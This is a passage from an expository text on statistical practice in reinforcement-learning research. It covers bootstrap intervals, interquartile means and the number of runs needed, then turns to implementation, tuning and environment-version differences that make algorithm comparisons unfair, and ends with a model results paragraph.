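Normalizing by another algorithm's scores is riskier, because the choice of algorithm can change the ranking. Suppose A scores 100 and 400 on two tasks, and B scores 200 on both. Divided by A's scores, B's results are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so B beats A's average of 1. If we divide by B's scores instead, A gets 0.5 and 2 and wins by the same margin.

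The stratified bootstrap that Agarwal and colleagues recommend resamples the runs of each task separately, so every resample keeps the same number of scores per task. For example, three runs on each of two tasks might score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 on the first task and 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 on the second, with a mean of 0.65. One resample might contain 0.2, 0.2 and 0.7 from the first task and 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 from the second, with a mean of 0.67. If the six scores were drawn from the combined pool instead, some resamples would consist mostly of scores from the easier task, and differences in task difficulty would be counted as variation between runs.

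Random variation on different tasks partly cancels out, so the combined score is easier to estimate than the score on any single task. In tests on 26 Atari games, the stratified intervals had roughly the right error rate with ten runs per game but were too narrow with three. For a mean, the interval is expected to be about 18 percent too narrow with three runs per task and 5 percent too narrow with ten.

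These intervals indicate how much the result might change with new runs on the same tasks, but not with a different set of tasks. When Agarwal and colleagues also resampled the games, the intervals became much wider.

### Means, medians and the middle half

One extreme task can dominate a mean. Two algorithms in the study had human-normalised scores above 50 on the Atari game James Bond. In a mean over 55 games, such a score adds more than 0.9, nearly as much as reaching human level on every game would. The median of the task averages avoids this problem but ignores most of the data. With 26 games, it is the average of the two middle scores, so an algorithm could score zero on nearly half the games without changing it.

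The interquartile mean (IQM) is a compromise. It pools the scores of all runs on all tasks, drops the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. Take two tasks with four runs each and these eight scores:

0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 1.0, 1.2, 4.2

The mean is 1.0, and the score of 4.2 accounts for more than half of it. The IQM is the mean of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0, which is 0.625.

A performance profile plots the whole set of scores. For each threshold τ, it shows the share of runs that score above τ:

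$$F(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of runs with a score above } \tau}{\text{number of all runs}}$$

In the example, seven of the eight runs score above 0, four above 0.5 and two above 1, so the curve falls from 88 percent to 50 and then 25. If one algorithm's curve is higher everywhere, that algorithm is better at every level of performance. More often the curves cross. On the full Atari benchmark, IQN had more runs than Rainbow above twice the human score, but Rainbow had more above lower thresholds.

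The probability of improvement is the chance that a random run of one algorithm beats a random run of another on the same task, averaged over tasks. If A scores 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 and B scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, A wins five of the nine possible pairings, so the probability is 56 percent. A tie counts as half a win. The measure ignores the size of the win, so a uniform gain of 1 percent can look as good as one of 100 percent. It also makes the differences in the power calculation easier to interpret. For bell-shaped scores, a difference of one standard deviation means that the better algorithm wins 76 percent of pairings. A difference of half a standard deviation, which takes 63 runs to detect, means that it wins 64 percent.

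### Failed runs that the IQM hides

Dropping the lowest quarter protects the IQM from a freak result, but failed runs usually land in that quarter. Suppose that an algorithm scores 0.9 when it works and 0 when it fails:

| Share of runs that fail | Mean | IQM |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| 40% | 0.54 | 0.63 |

An algorithm that scores 0.85 in every run has a higher mean but a lower IQM than the one that fails in a tenth of its runs. Because the IQM pools scores across tasks, the low scores it omits can all come from the same few tasks. If an algorithm never works on six of 26 games, those games produce the lowest 23 percent of its scores, and the IQM leaves them all out.

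Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, prefer the mean because it includes the lower tail. Agarwal and colleagues offer partial remedies. One is the mean of the worst quarter of runs, which the IQM omits. Another is the optimality gap, the average amount by which runs fall short of a target such as 1.0. A performance profile also shows failures, because they lower its curve at the left edge. An author who reports an IQM should add at least one of these, or the share of runs that failed on each task.

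### The 100-run study

The 100 runs per game that Agarwal and colleagues made for Atari 100k, described earlier with the re-scoring of CURL, also show how many runs the benchmark needs. The whole study took 18,200 runs and 2,400 to 3,600 GPU-days. The team drew many smaller sets from the 100 runs to see what a laboratory with three, five or ten runs might have reported.

The medians varied so much that published values often lay far from the value expected for that number of runs. DER may be better than another algorithm, OTR, although OTR has the higher published score. The study concluded that medians need about 50 to 100 runs per game, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers considered enough. In one test, the researchers compared the algorithm SPR with a copy whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. Using medians, they needed 25 runs to establish a 25 percent improvement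 and 100 runs for a 10 percent improvement. When they left the scores unchanged, two sets of 100 runs could still differ by 20 percent.

The IQM needed far fewer runs to detect the same improvements, and its expected value depended less on the number of runs. SPR's expected median differed by 0.05 between three runs and 100, but its expected IQM differed by only 0.006. For comparison, SPR's average improvement over a rival, DrQ, was about 0.08. A laboratory that compared its own three-run median with a published 20-run median could see a difference that came largely from the number of runs.

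Agarwal and colleagues also re-analysed nine algorithms on six tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, using results after 100,000 and 500,000 steps. All but one had been presented as an improvement on at least one earlier method in the group. The researchers resampled the runs 200,000 times and counted how often each algorithm took each rank. Most algorithms did not consistently rank above the methods they were said to improve on, and many of the intervals for the average scores overlapped heavily.

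The runs did not establish many of the reported improvements. The paper goes further and concludes that these improvements are spurious, but some may be real and too small to confirm with about ten runs per task. The individual runs of three algorithms were also unavailable, so their intervals had to come from a different method.

### Intervals or significance tests

Colas, Mathieu and their colleagues recommend significance tests, but Agarwal and colleagues advise against them because a test reduces the evidence to a yes or no. With 5 to 15 runs, SPR's improvement over DER was not significant, but more runs showed it was real. A reader told only of "no significant difference" might have dismissed a better algorithm. A reader can also make too much of a trivial difference, because with enough runs it becomes significant.

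An interval for the difference gives more information than a significance test. With five runs, the interval for SPR's lead over DrQ ran from −0.09 to 0.18, so the data were compatible with both a small loss and a large gain. The interval also shows the test result, because a 95 percent interval that excludes zero normally corresponds to a significant result at the 5 percent level. Tests are still necessary when a decision has to follow a fixed rule, as in AdaStop. On a single task with few runs, the interval should come from Welch's method, because replacing a sound test with a bootstrap interval would worsen the error rate.

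### Whether anyone can afford enough runs

Jordan and colleagues doubt that better statistics can make comparisons based on a few runs reliable. They studied eight algorithms on 14 small tasks, such as balancing a pole and crossing a grid. These tasks run so fast that the team could run each algorithm about 334,000 times per task and treat the results as its true performance. They then simulated 1,000 studies at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 runs per algorithm on each task.

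Bootstrap intervals reached their stated error rate at 10, 50 or 100 runs, depending on the task weights. Where ten runs were enough, it was because the intervals were too wide to separate the algorithms. Even with 100 runs and equal weights, the average interval was 0.15 wide on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1. Identifying the best algorithm could take 1,000 runs or more, unless one was clearly ahead on every task. *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), an earlier paper that Jordan co-wrote, sets the weights using an imaginary game. One player picks an algorithm to get the highest score, and an opponent picks the tasks and yardsticks to make that score as low as possible. This prevents an algorithm from winning merely because the weights suit it, but Jordan and colleagues found that such weights increase the uncertainty. According to Agarwal and colleagues,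 the 2020 paper recommends between 1,000 and 10,000 runs per task.

These numbers are higher than the ten runs that gave Agarwal and colleagues reasonable intervals, partly because Jordan and colleagues set a harder task. They require the intervals of all eight algorithms to be right at the same time, and they normalise by algorithms whose averages have to be estimated from the same few runs. Most importantly, they want to identify the best algorithm, while Agarwal and colleagues want an interval that reflects the uncertainty accurately, even if it is too wide to show which algorithm is best.

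Large benchmarks require a lot of computing time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that five full-length runs on each of about 50 Atari games take more than 1,000 GPU-days, so 100 runs per game would take more than 20,000. Robot simulations need less computing time, and the 2026 study of PPO and SAC described earlier made 100 runs on each of 59 tasks.

Jordan and colleagues would rather see more experiments on how algorithms work. Of 144 non-theoretical reinforcement-learning papers at a 2022 conference, 131 compared performance, but only 51 included such an experiment. In one example, they tested exploration methods in a small maze. Starting episodes in rarely visited places improved the policy over more of the maze than giving the agent a bonus for visiting them. Such a result can help other researchers even if nobody knows which method would top a benchmark. These experiments still need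 repeated runs, and theirs used 100.

### Whether to aggregate at all

In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) objects to reducing a suite to one number, however carefully computed. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow on several subsets of Atari games, using five runs per game, and found that the ranking changed dramatically with the choice of games. The comparison used the IQM and stratified bootstrap intervals, which Castro had helped recommend as a co-author of the paper by Agarwal and colleagues.

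Suppose, for example, that A leads B by 0.3 on each of 12 games and trails by 0.2 on each of 14. A's average over all 26 games is 0.03 higher, but removing any three of the 12 games on which A leads would put B ahead. More runs would make these averages more precise but wouldn't settle which set of games is the right one.

Castro recommends analysing each game separately and asking where the gains occur, whether those games have something in common and whether the pattern holds under different settings. This loses the main statistical benefit of a suite, because five runs on 26 games give 130 scores for an aggregate but only five for each game, enough to detect only differences of about two standard deviations or more. Even if the algorithms were identical, testing all 26 games at the 5 percent level would produce 1.3 false positives on average, and a Bonferroni correction roughly doubles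 the runs needed per game.

An author can report both the aggregate and the per-task results if the list of tasks was fixed before the first run. The aggregate and its interval then apply only to that list, and a plot of the difference on each task shows whether a few tasks account for most of the lead. A pattern found this way, such as larger gains in games with rare rewards, is a hypothesis that needs new runs to test, but the author can concentrate those runs on a few games.

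## Checking that both algorithms were treated alike, and writing it up

More runs make a comparison more precise, but they don't make it fair. If one algorithm has better code, better settings or an easier version of the task, a hundred runs will only measure that advantage more precisely. Besides the test protocol, an author has to check each algorithm's code, settings, tuning effort and version of the task.

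### One algorithm, several programs

Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO and DDPG with code from several public sources, including two libraries called OpenAI Baselines and rllab. Every policy network had two layers of 64 units. Each cell gives the mean and standard error of five runs after two million steps:

| Algorithm | Code | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | Original 2015 code | 2,674 ± 227 | 1,939 ± 140 |
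| TRPO | OpenAI Baselines | 2,828 ± 70 | 205 ± 256 |
| TRPO | rllab | 1,303 ± 89 | 834 ± 317 |
| DDPG | OpenAI Baselines | 1,632 ± 459 | 4,198 ± 606 |
| DDPG | rllabplusplus | 593 ± 155 | 2,771 ± 535 |
| DDPG | rllab | 749 ± 271 | 1,573 ± 385 |

On Hopper, the OpenAI Baselines version of TRPO scores 1,196 points higher than the Baselines DDPG, but rllab's TRPO scores 329 points lower than that same DDPG. On HalfCheetah, the Baselines DDPG beats the original TRPO code by 2,259 points, while rllab's DDPG loses to it by 366. The two smaller leads could be due to chance, but the choice of code clearly affects scores more than many of the improvements that papers report.

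The scores differ partly because the programs do not implement quite the same algorithm. For example, rllab's TRPO predicted returns with a linear function because that version of the library offered no neural network for this. The score of 205 also depends heavily on the policy network's activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its input. With a different activation function, the same code scored 1,045.

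Newer libraries also produce different results for the same algorithm. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025), Hundal, Xiao and colleagues ran PPO from five libraries on 56 Atari games, with the same settings and five runs per game. Half of the runs with Stable-Baselines3, CleanRL and OpenAI Baselines beat a professional human tester, compared with fewer than 15 percent of the runs with RLlib and Tianshou. Tianshou's developers traced their low scores to a misleading code example in their own repository.

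The three better libraries had similar overall results but differed significantly on nine games. Chance alone would produce about three such differences in 56 tests, and only four of the nine would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. Two of those four, on Atlantis and Double Dunk, arose because OpenAI Baselines let episodes run beyond 108,000 frames, where the other two libraries stopped. With the same limit in all three libraries, neither difference was significant. On Atlantis, the OpenAI Baselines average fell from 2,088,141 points to 848,218, close to the other two libraries' averages of 881,192 and 946,388.

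Hundal and colleagues also repeated three experiments in which Islam and colleagues had looked for the best DDPG settings on HalfCheetah, but used the DDPG code from Stable-Baselines3. The best batch size was the same, but the recommended network no longer beat a smaller one, and leaving the rewards unscaled no longer helped. Five runs per setting may have been too few to detect some real differences, so the change of library may not explain both results.

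*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* re-examines the comparison of SAC with DDPG on HalfCheetah from the paper that introduced SAC. With 30 runs instead of the original five, SAC scored lower than the published result. Its average matched that result only when training began with 10,000 random steps. Some examples in the SAC code include these steps, but the SAC paper does not mention them.

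The DDPG code may have mishandled the time limit. A HalfCheetah episode ends after 1,000 steps only because time runs out, so the critic's target for the last step should still include the predicted future reward. Code that treats the time limit as if the robot had fallen leaves this term out. If the robot earns 5 points per step and the discount factor is 0.99, the correct target is about 5 / (1 − 0.99) = 500, and the faulty one is 5. Whether the original experiment had this bug is unclear. With better settings, and without the random steps for either algorithm, DDPG was competitive with SAC and probably better.

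### Why identical settings can be unfair

The size of the policy network alone can determine whether an algorithm works. When Henderson and colleagues gave PPO a network with two layers of 64 units, it scored 2,790 on Hopper. With layers of 400 and 300 units, it scored 61, which means the robot fell almost at once.

PPO may still be able to use a large network. Henderson and colleagues measured how much each update changed the network's behaviour, and the change was about 33 times as large for the larger network. A smaller learning rate or a tighter limit on updates might have fixed the problem, but the researchers changed only one setting at a time.

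DDPG was much less sensitive, scoring 1,632 with the small network and 1,419 with the large one. PPO therefore wins by 1,158 points if both algorithms use the small network, and DDPG wins by 1,358 if both use the large one. A paper could report either result and truthfully say that the two algorithms had identical networks. It is fairer to let each algorithm use the settings that suit it, and to spend the same effort finding them for each.

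### Tuning one's own method harder

Authors know their own method well and have often spent months adjusting it, but they may spend only an afternoon on the baseline. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* calls this the designer's curse. In one example, a new algorithm easily beats DQN on a lunar-lander task when DQN uses default settings chosen for another task, but DQN does much better once somebody tunes it for the lander. In a published case that Castro describes, the paper on the SimPLe algorithm claimed that SimPLe outperformed Rainbow on Atari 100k, but a later study found that a properly tuned Rainbow was significantly stronger.

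Trying more settings raises the reported score even if none of them is better. Suppose that two algorithms are identical and that single Hopper runs have a standard deviation of 524 points, as before. An author tries 100 settings of one algorithm, with three runs each, and leaves the other at its defaults. If the settings make no difference, the best of the 100 averages will still exceed the true mean by about

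$$2.51 \times \frac{524}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 760$$

points. This is the error behind SUNRISE's maximum over settings, and new runs remove it just as new episodes do for a selected checkpoint.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends first choosing the settings, then running the chosen settings again with new seeds. An experimenter should try the same number of settings for each algorithm. If one algorithm has one adjustable number and the other has two, that might mean six values for the first algorithm and a three-by-two grid for the second.

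The second stage gives an unbiased score for the chosen settings, but they may not be the best ones, and the interval does not show how much the result would change if the author repeated the tuning. To estimate that, the paper proposes resampling the tuning runs many times and picking the settings with the best average each time. The spread of the winning scores is a useful estimate of this variation, but their mean is still too high because each score is the maximum of several noisy averages.

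Authors should state the tuning budget so that readers can check it. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) gave every algorithm 250 trials of at most five million steps, with a test of 100 episodes every million steps. The tuning software stopped unpromising trials early, so the algorithms may still have received different amounts of training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* offers a model sentence in which all algorithms were tuned with "30 validation runs", but even this doesn't make clear whether each algorithm had 30 runs or all of them shared 30.

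Reporting the score for every size of tuning budget is more informative. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this for its method, BGP, on a maze task. The team trained policies with 60 combinations of settings and simulated a user who tries settings one after another. BGP's expected success rate was 65 percent after one trial, 80 percent after 35 and 84 percent after 200. The best of three tuned competitors reached 53 percent, so BGP's lead does not depend on a long search. But BGP's designers chose the 60 combinations, so their knowledge of the method had already partly tuned the range.

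An author who can't tune both algorithms equally can deliberately favour the baseline. If the new method still wins with fewer tuning trials or a smaller network, unequal effort cannot explain the result. Untuned defaults are reasonable for testing which software package works better as shipped.

### Which Hopper?

*Can we hop in general?* tested whether results carry over between the two Hoppers introduced at the start, one from OpenAI Gym and one from DeepMind Control. It trained SAC and two model-based algorithms, MBPO and ALM, which also learn to predict the environment. Each had 30 seeds and 500,000 steps. MBPO and ALM matched or beat SAC on the Gym version, but on the DeepMind version they earned no reward, while SAC learned a little.

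The DeepMind robot has an extra joint, its reward per step lies between 0 and 1, and episodes continue after a fall. To test whether the last difference was responsible, the team removed early termination from the Gym version. MBPO then performed poorly, but SAC and ALM did about as well as before, so termination alone does not explain the results.

The fourth algorithm, DIAYN, receives no reward from the task and is trained to produce behaviours that are easy to tell apart. It found several ways of moving in its original Gym experiments, but on the DeepMind version it learned to fall into different motionless poses.

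All four algorithms were first published with results from Gym, so their usual settings may suit the Gym version. The experiment is also not evidence against model-based methods in general, since another one, TD-MPC2, does well on the DeepMind Hopper. But writing only "Hopper" leaves out which version was used, and that can change the ranking.

Environment versions also differ within one collection, and Gymnasium marks them with a suffix, as in Hopper-v5. According to Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, version 5 corrected the friction of Walker2d's right foot, which had been 0.9 while the left foot had 1.9. It also stopped giving the upright bonus for steps on which the robot was no longer upright. On Hopper, the bonus change should lower the score by at most one point per episode, because the episode ends at that step anyway, but the friction change alters how Walker2d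 moves.

*Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020) warns that MuJoCo 2.0, used with Gym releases up to at least 0.15.4, set the contact forces in the robot's observations to zero. Results from that combination are not comparable with earlier results.

Most software updates are probably harmless. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) compared software releases on three simple MuJoCo tasks, keeping the task version fixed, and found no difference larger than rounding error in 75 pairs of releases. The tasks did not include Hopper. Rounding errors can still change a single run, as described earlier, but they should not favour one algorithm. Authors should give the task version first and then the software releases. *Population-Free Pareto Tracking for Sample-Efficient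 Multi-Policy MORL* (2025) gives both in one sentence, naming MuJoCo 3.3.0, version 5 of the tasks and Gymnasium 1.1.1.

### Copied numbers and shared runs

Copying a baseline's score from an earlier paper saves computing time, but it introduces every difference described so far into the comparison. Henderson and colleagues list three published results for TRPO on Hopper, all after 500 training iterations. One is an average of 1,183, and the other two are maxima of 2,486 and 3,669. A new method that scores 2,700 would beat TRPO easily, narrowly or not at all, depending on which paper its author copied from.

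Readers often cannot find out whether the tasks match. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) notes that many publications do not say which version of the Gym tasks they used. *Task-Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains why its scores on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, were lower than those in an earlier study. That study used version 1, and version 2 has completely new reward functions and observations three times as large.

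Shared records of individual runs solve part of the problem. *Open RL Benchmark* holds nearly 25,000 runs, with their settings, the exact versions of the supporting software and the command that started each run. Anyone can download the scores and summarize them with another statistic. In one case study, researchers took existing PPO runs from Stable-Baselines3, retrieved the code and commands behind them, and changed only how PPO estimates future reward. They made three new runs per task. The changed version did worse on Atari games and about equally well on the MuJoCo and Box2D tasks. Three runs are few, but other differences in code or settings cannot explain the result, because the researchers changed nothing else.

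A recomputation is fair if both sets of runs use the same task version and number of steps and record the same kind of score, and if both algorithms had comparable tuning. The database does not guarantee this, because its libraries evaluate policies in different ways and use different names for similar measurements. If one library saved only training returns and the other saved separate tests, someone has to run one of the algorithms again. *Minari* (2026) is an equivalent for offline reinforcement learning. It stores a description of the original environment with each set of recorded data, so that researchers can test a policy on the same task that produced its training data.

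### Reading a published curve

A reader who has only the paper can still check a good deal:

1. **Identify the task and the axes.** A Hopper return of 300 is poor on the Gym version, for which *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists returns from 13 to 3,749. On the DeepMind version, it would be good. The horizontal axis may count steps, episodes or updates, and the vertical axis may show training or test returns.
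2. **Look for falls.** Scores from a single run nearly always drop somewhere. If a line never does, it is probably a running maximum or a top-k average. Heavy smoothing can also produce a steady rise, so look for the words "best" or "max" in the text.
3. **If a table is headed "max", work out the number of evaluations.** Divide the number of training steps by the interval between tests. Then find the number of episodes per test. Without both numbers, nobody can estimate how much of the score is luck.
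4. **Find out what the band shows.** Narrow bands may be standard errors over a few runs, which can leave a gap even when the difference is not significant. The TD3 paper shades half a standard deviation, and some well-known papers do not define their bands at all.
5. **Count the runs.** If the text mentions ten and the results include eight, the author owes an explanation. Suppose the eight average 3,000 on Hopper. If the other two collapsed to the level of random actions, about 20 points, the true average is (8 × 3,000 + 2 × 20) / 10 = 2,404.
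6. **Compare the baseline with its original paper.** If it scores much lower on the same task version with the same statistic, suspect the code or the tuning.

Some questions need more than the paper:

| What the reader wants to know | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Average final score and rough area under the curve | The printed current-policy curve |
| Interval for the difference between two averages | The means, the number of runs and the meaning of the bands |
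| Current-policy scores behind a table of maxima | Every evaluation of every run |
| Average of the runs' maxima, the worst drawdowns or the share of failed runs | Every evaluation of every run |
| Score of the best checkpoint without selection bias | The return of every test episode, or the saved policies |
| Score of a better-tuned baseline | New training runs |

The current policy's latest evaluation cannot exceed the running maximum, but it can exceed a top-k average if the policy is improving.

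### A model paragraph

The following paragraph reports an invented comparison of two algorithms, A and B. A is better for users who keep the current policy late in training, but the data do not show which algorithm is better for users who save the best policy.

> We compared A with B on Hopper-v5, using Gymnasium 1.1.1 and MuJoCo 3.3.0. A differs from B only in the critic's update rule, and both use the same code, which extends Stable-Baselines3 2.6.0. We made 20 runs of each, with one million environment steps per run and a discount factor of 0.99. We tested the current policy before training and then every 10,000 steps, on ten complete episodes in a separate copy of the environment, with exploration off and the standard limit of 1,000 steps per episode. A run's final score is the mean undiscounted return over its last ten evaluations. A averaged 3,120 (standard deviation between runs 410)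 and B averaged 2,790 (520). The difference is 330, with a 95 percent Welch interval from 30 to 630. The learning curves show unsmoothed current-policy scores averaged over runs, with 95 percent t intervals. In each run we also saved the policy with the highest evaluation and tested it again on 100 new episodes. These policies averaged 3,410 for A (180) and 3,350 for B (240), a difference of 60 with an interval from −76 to 196. Selecting them took up to about one million extra simulated steps per run. We excluded no run because of its score, and B's average includes one run that scored 960. A power failure stopped one run of A at 640,000 steps, and we repeated it from the start with the same seed. We tuned both algorithms on the same task, with 30 settings each and three runs of one million steps per setting, and chose the settings with the highest average final score. The 20 reported runs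 of each algorithm use new seeds. We fixed the number of runs, their length and both statistics before starting them. Our repository contains the code, all the settings we tried, and every evaluation of every run, including the tuning runs and the interrupted one, with the return of each test episode.
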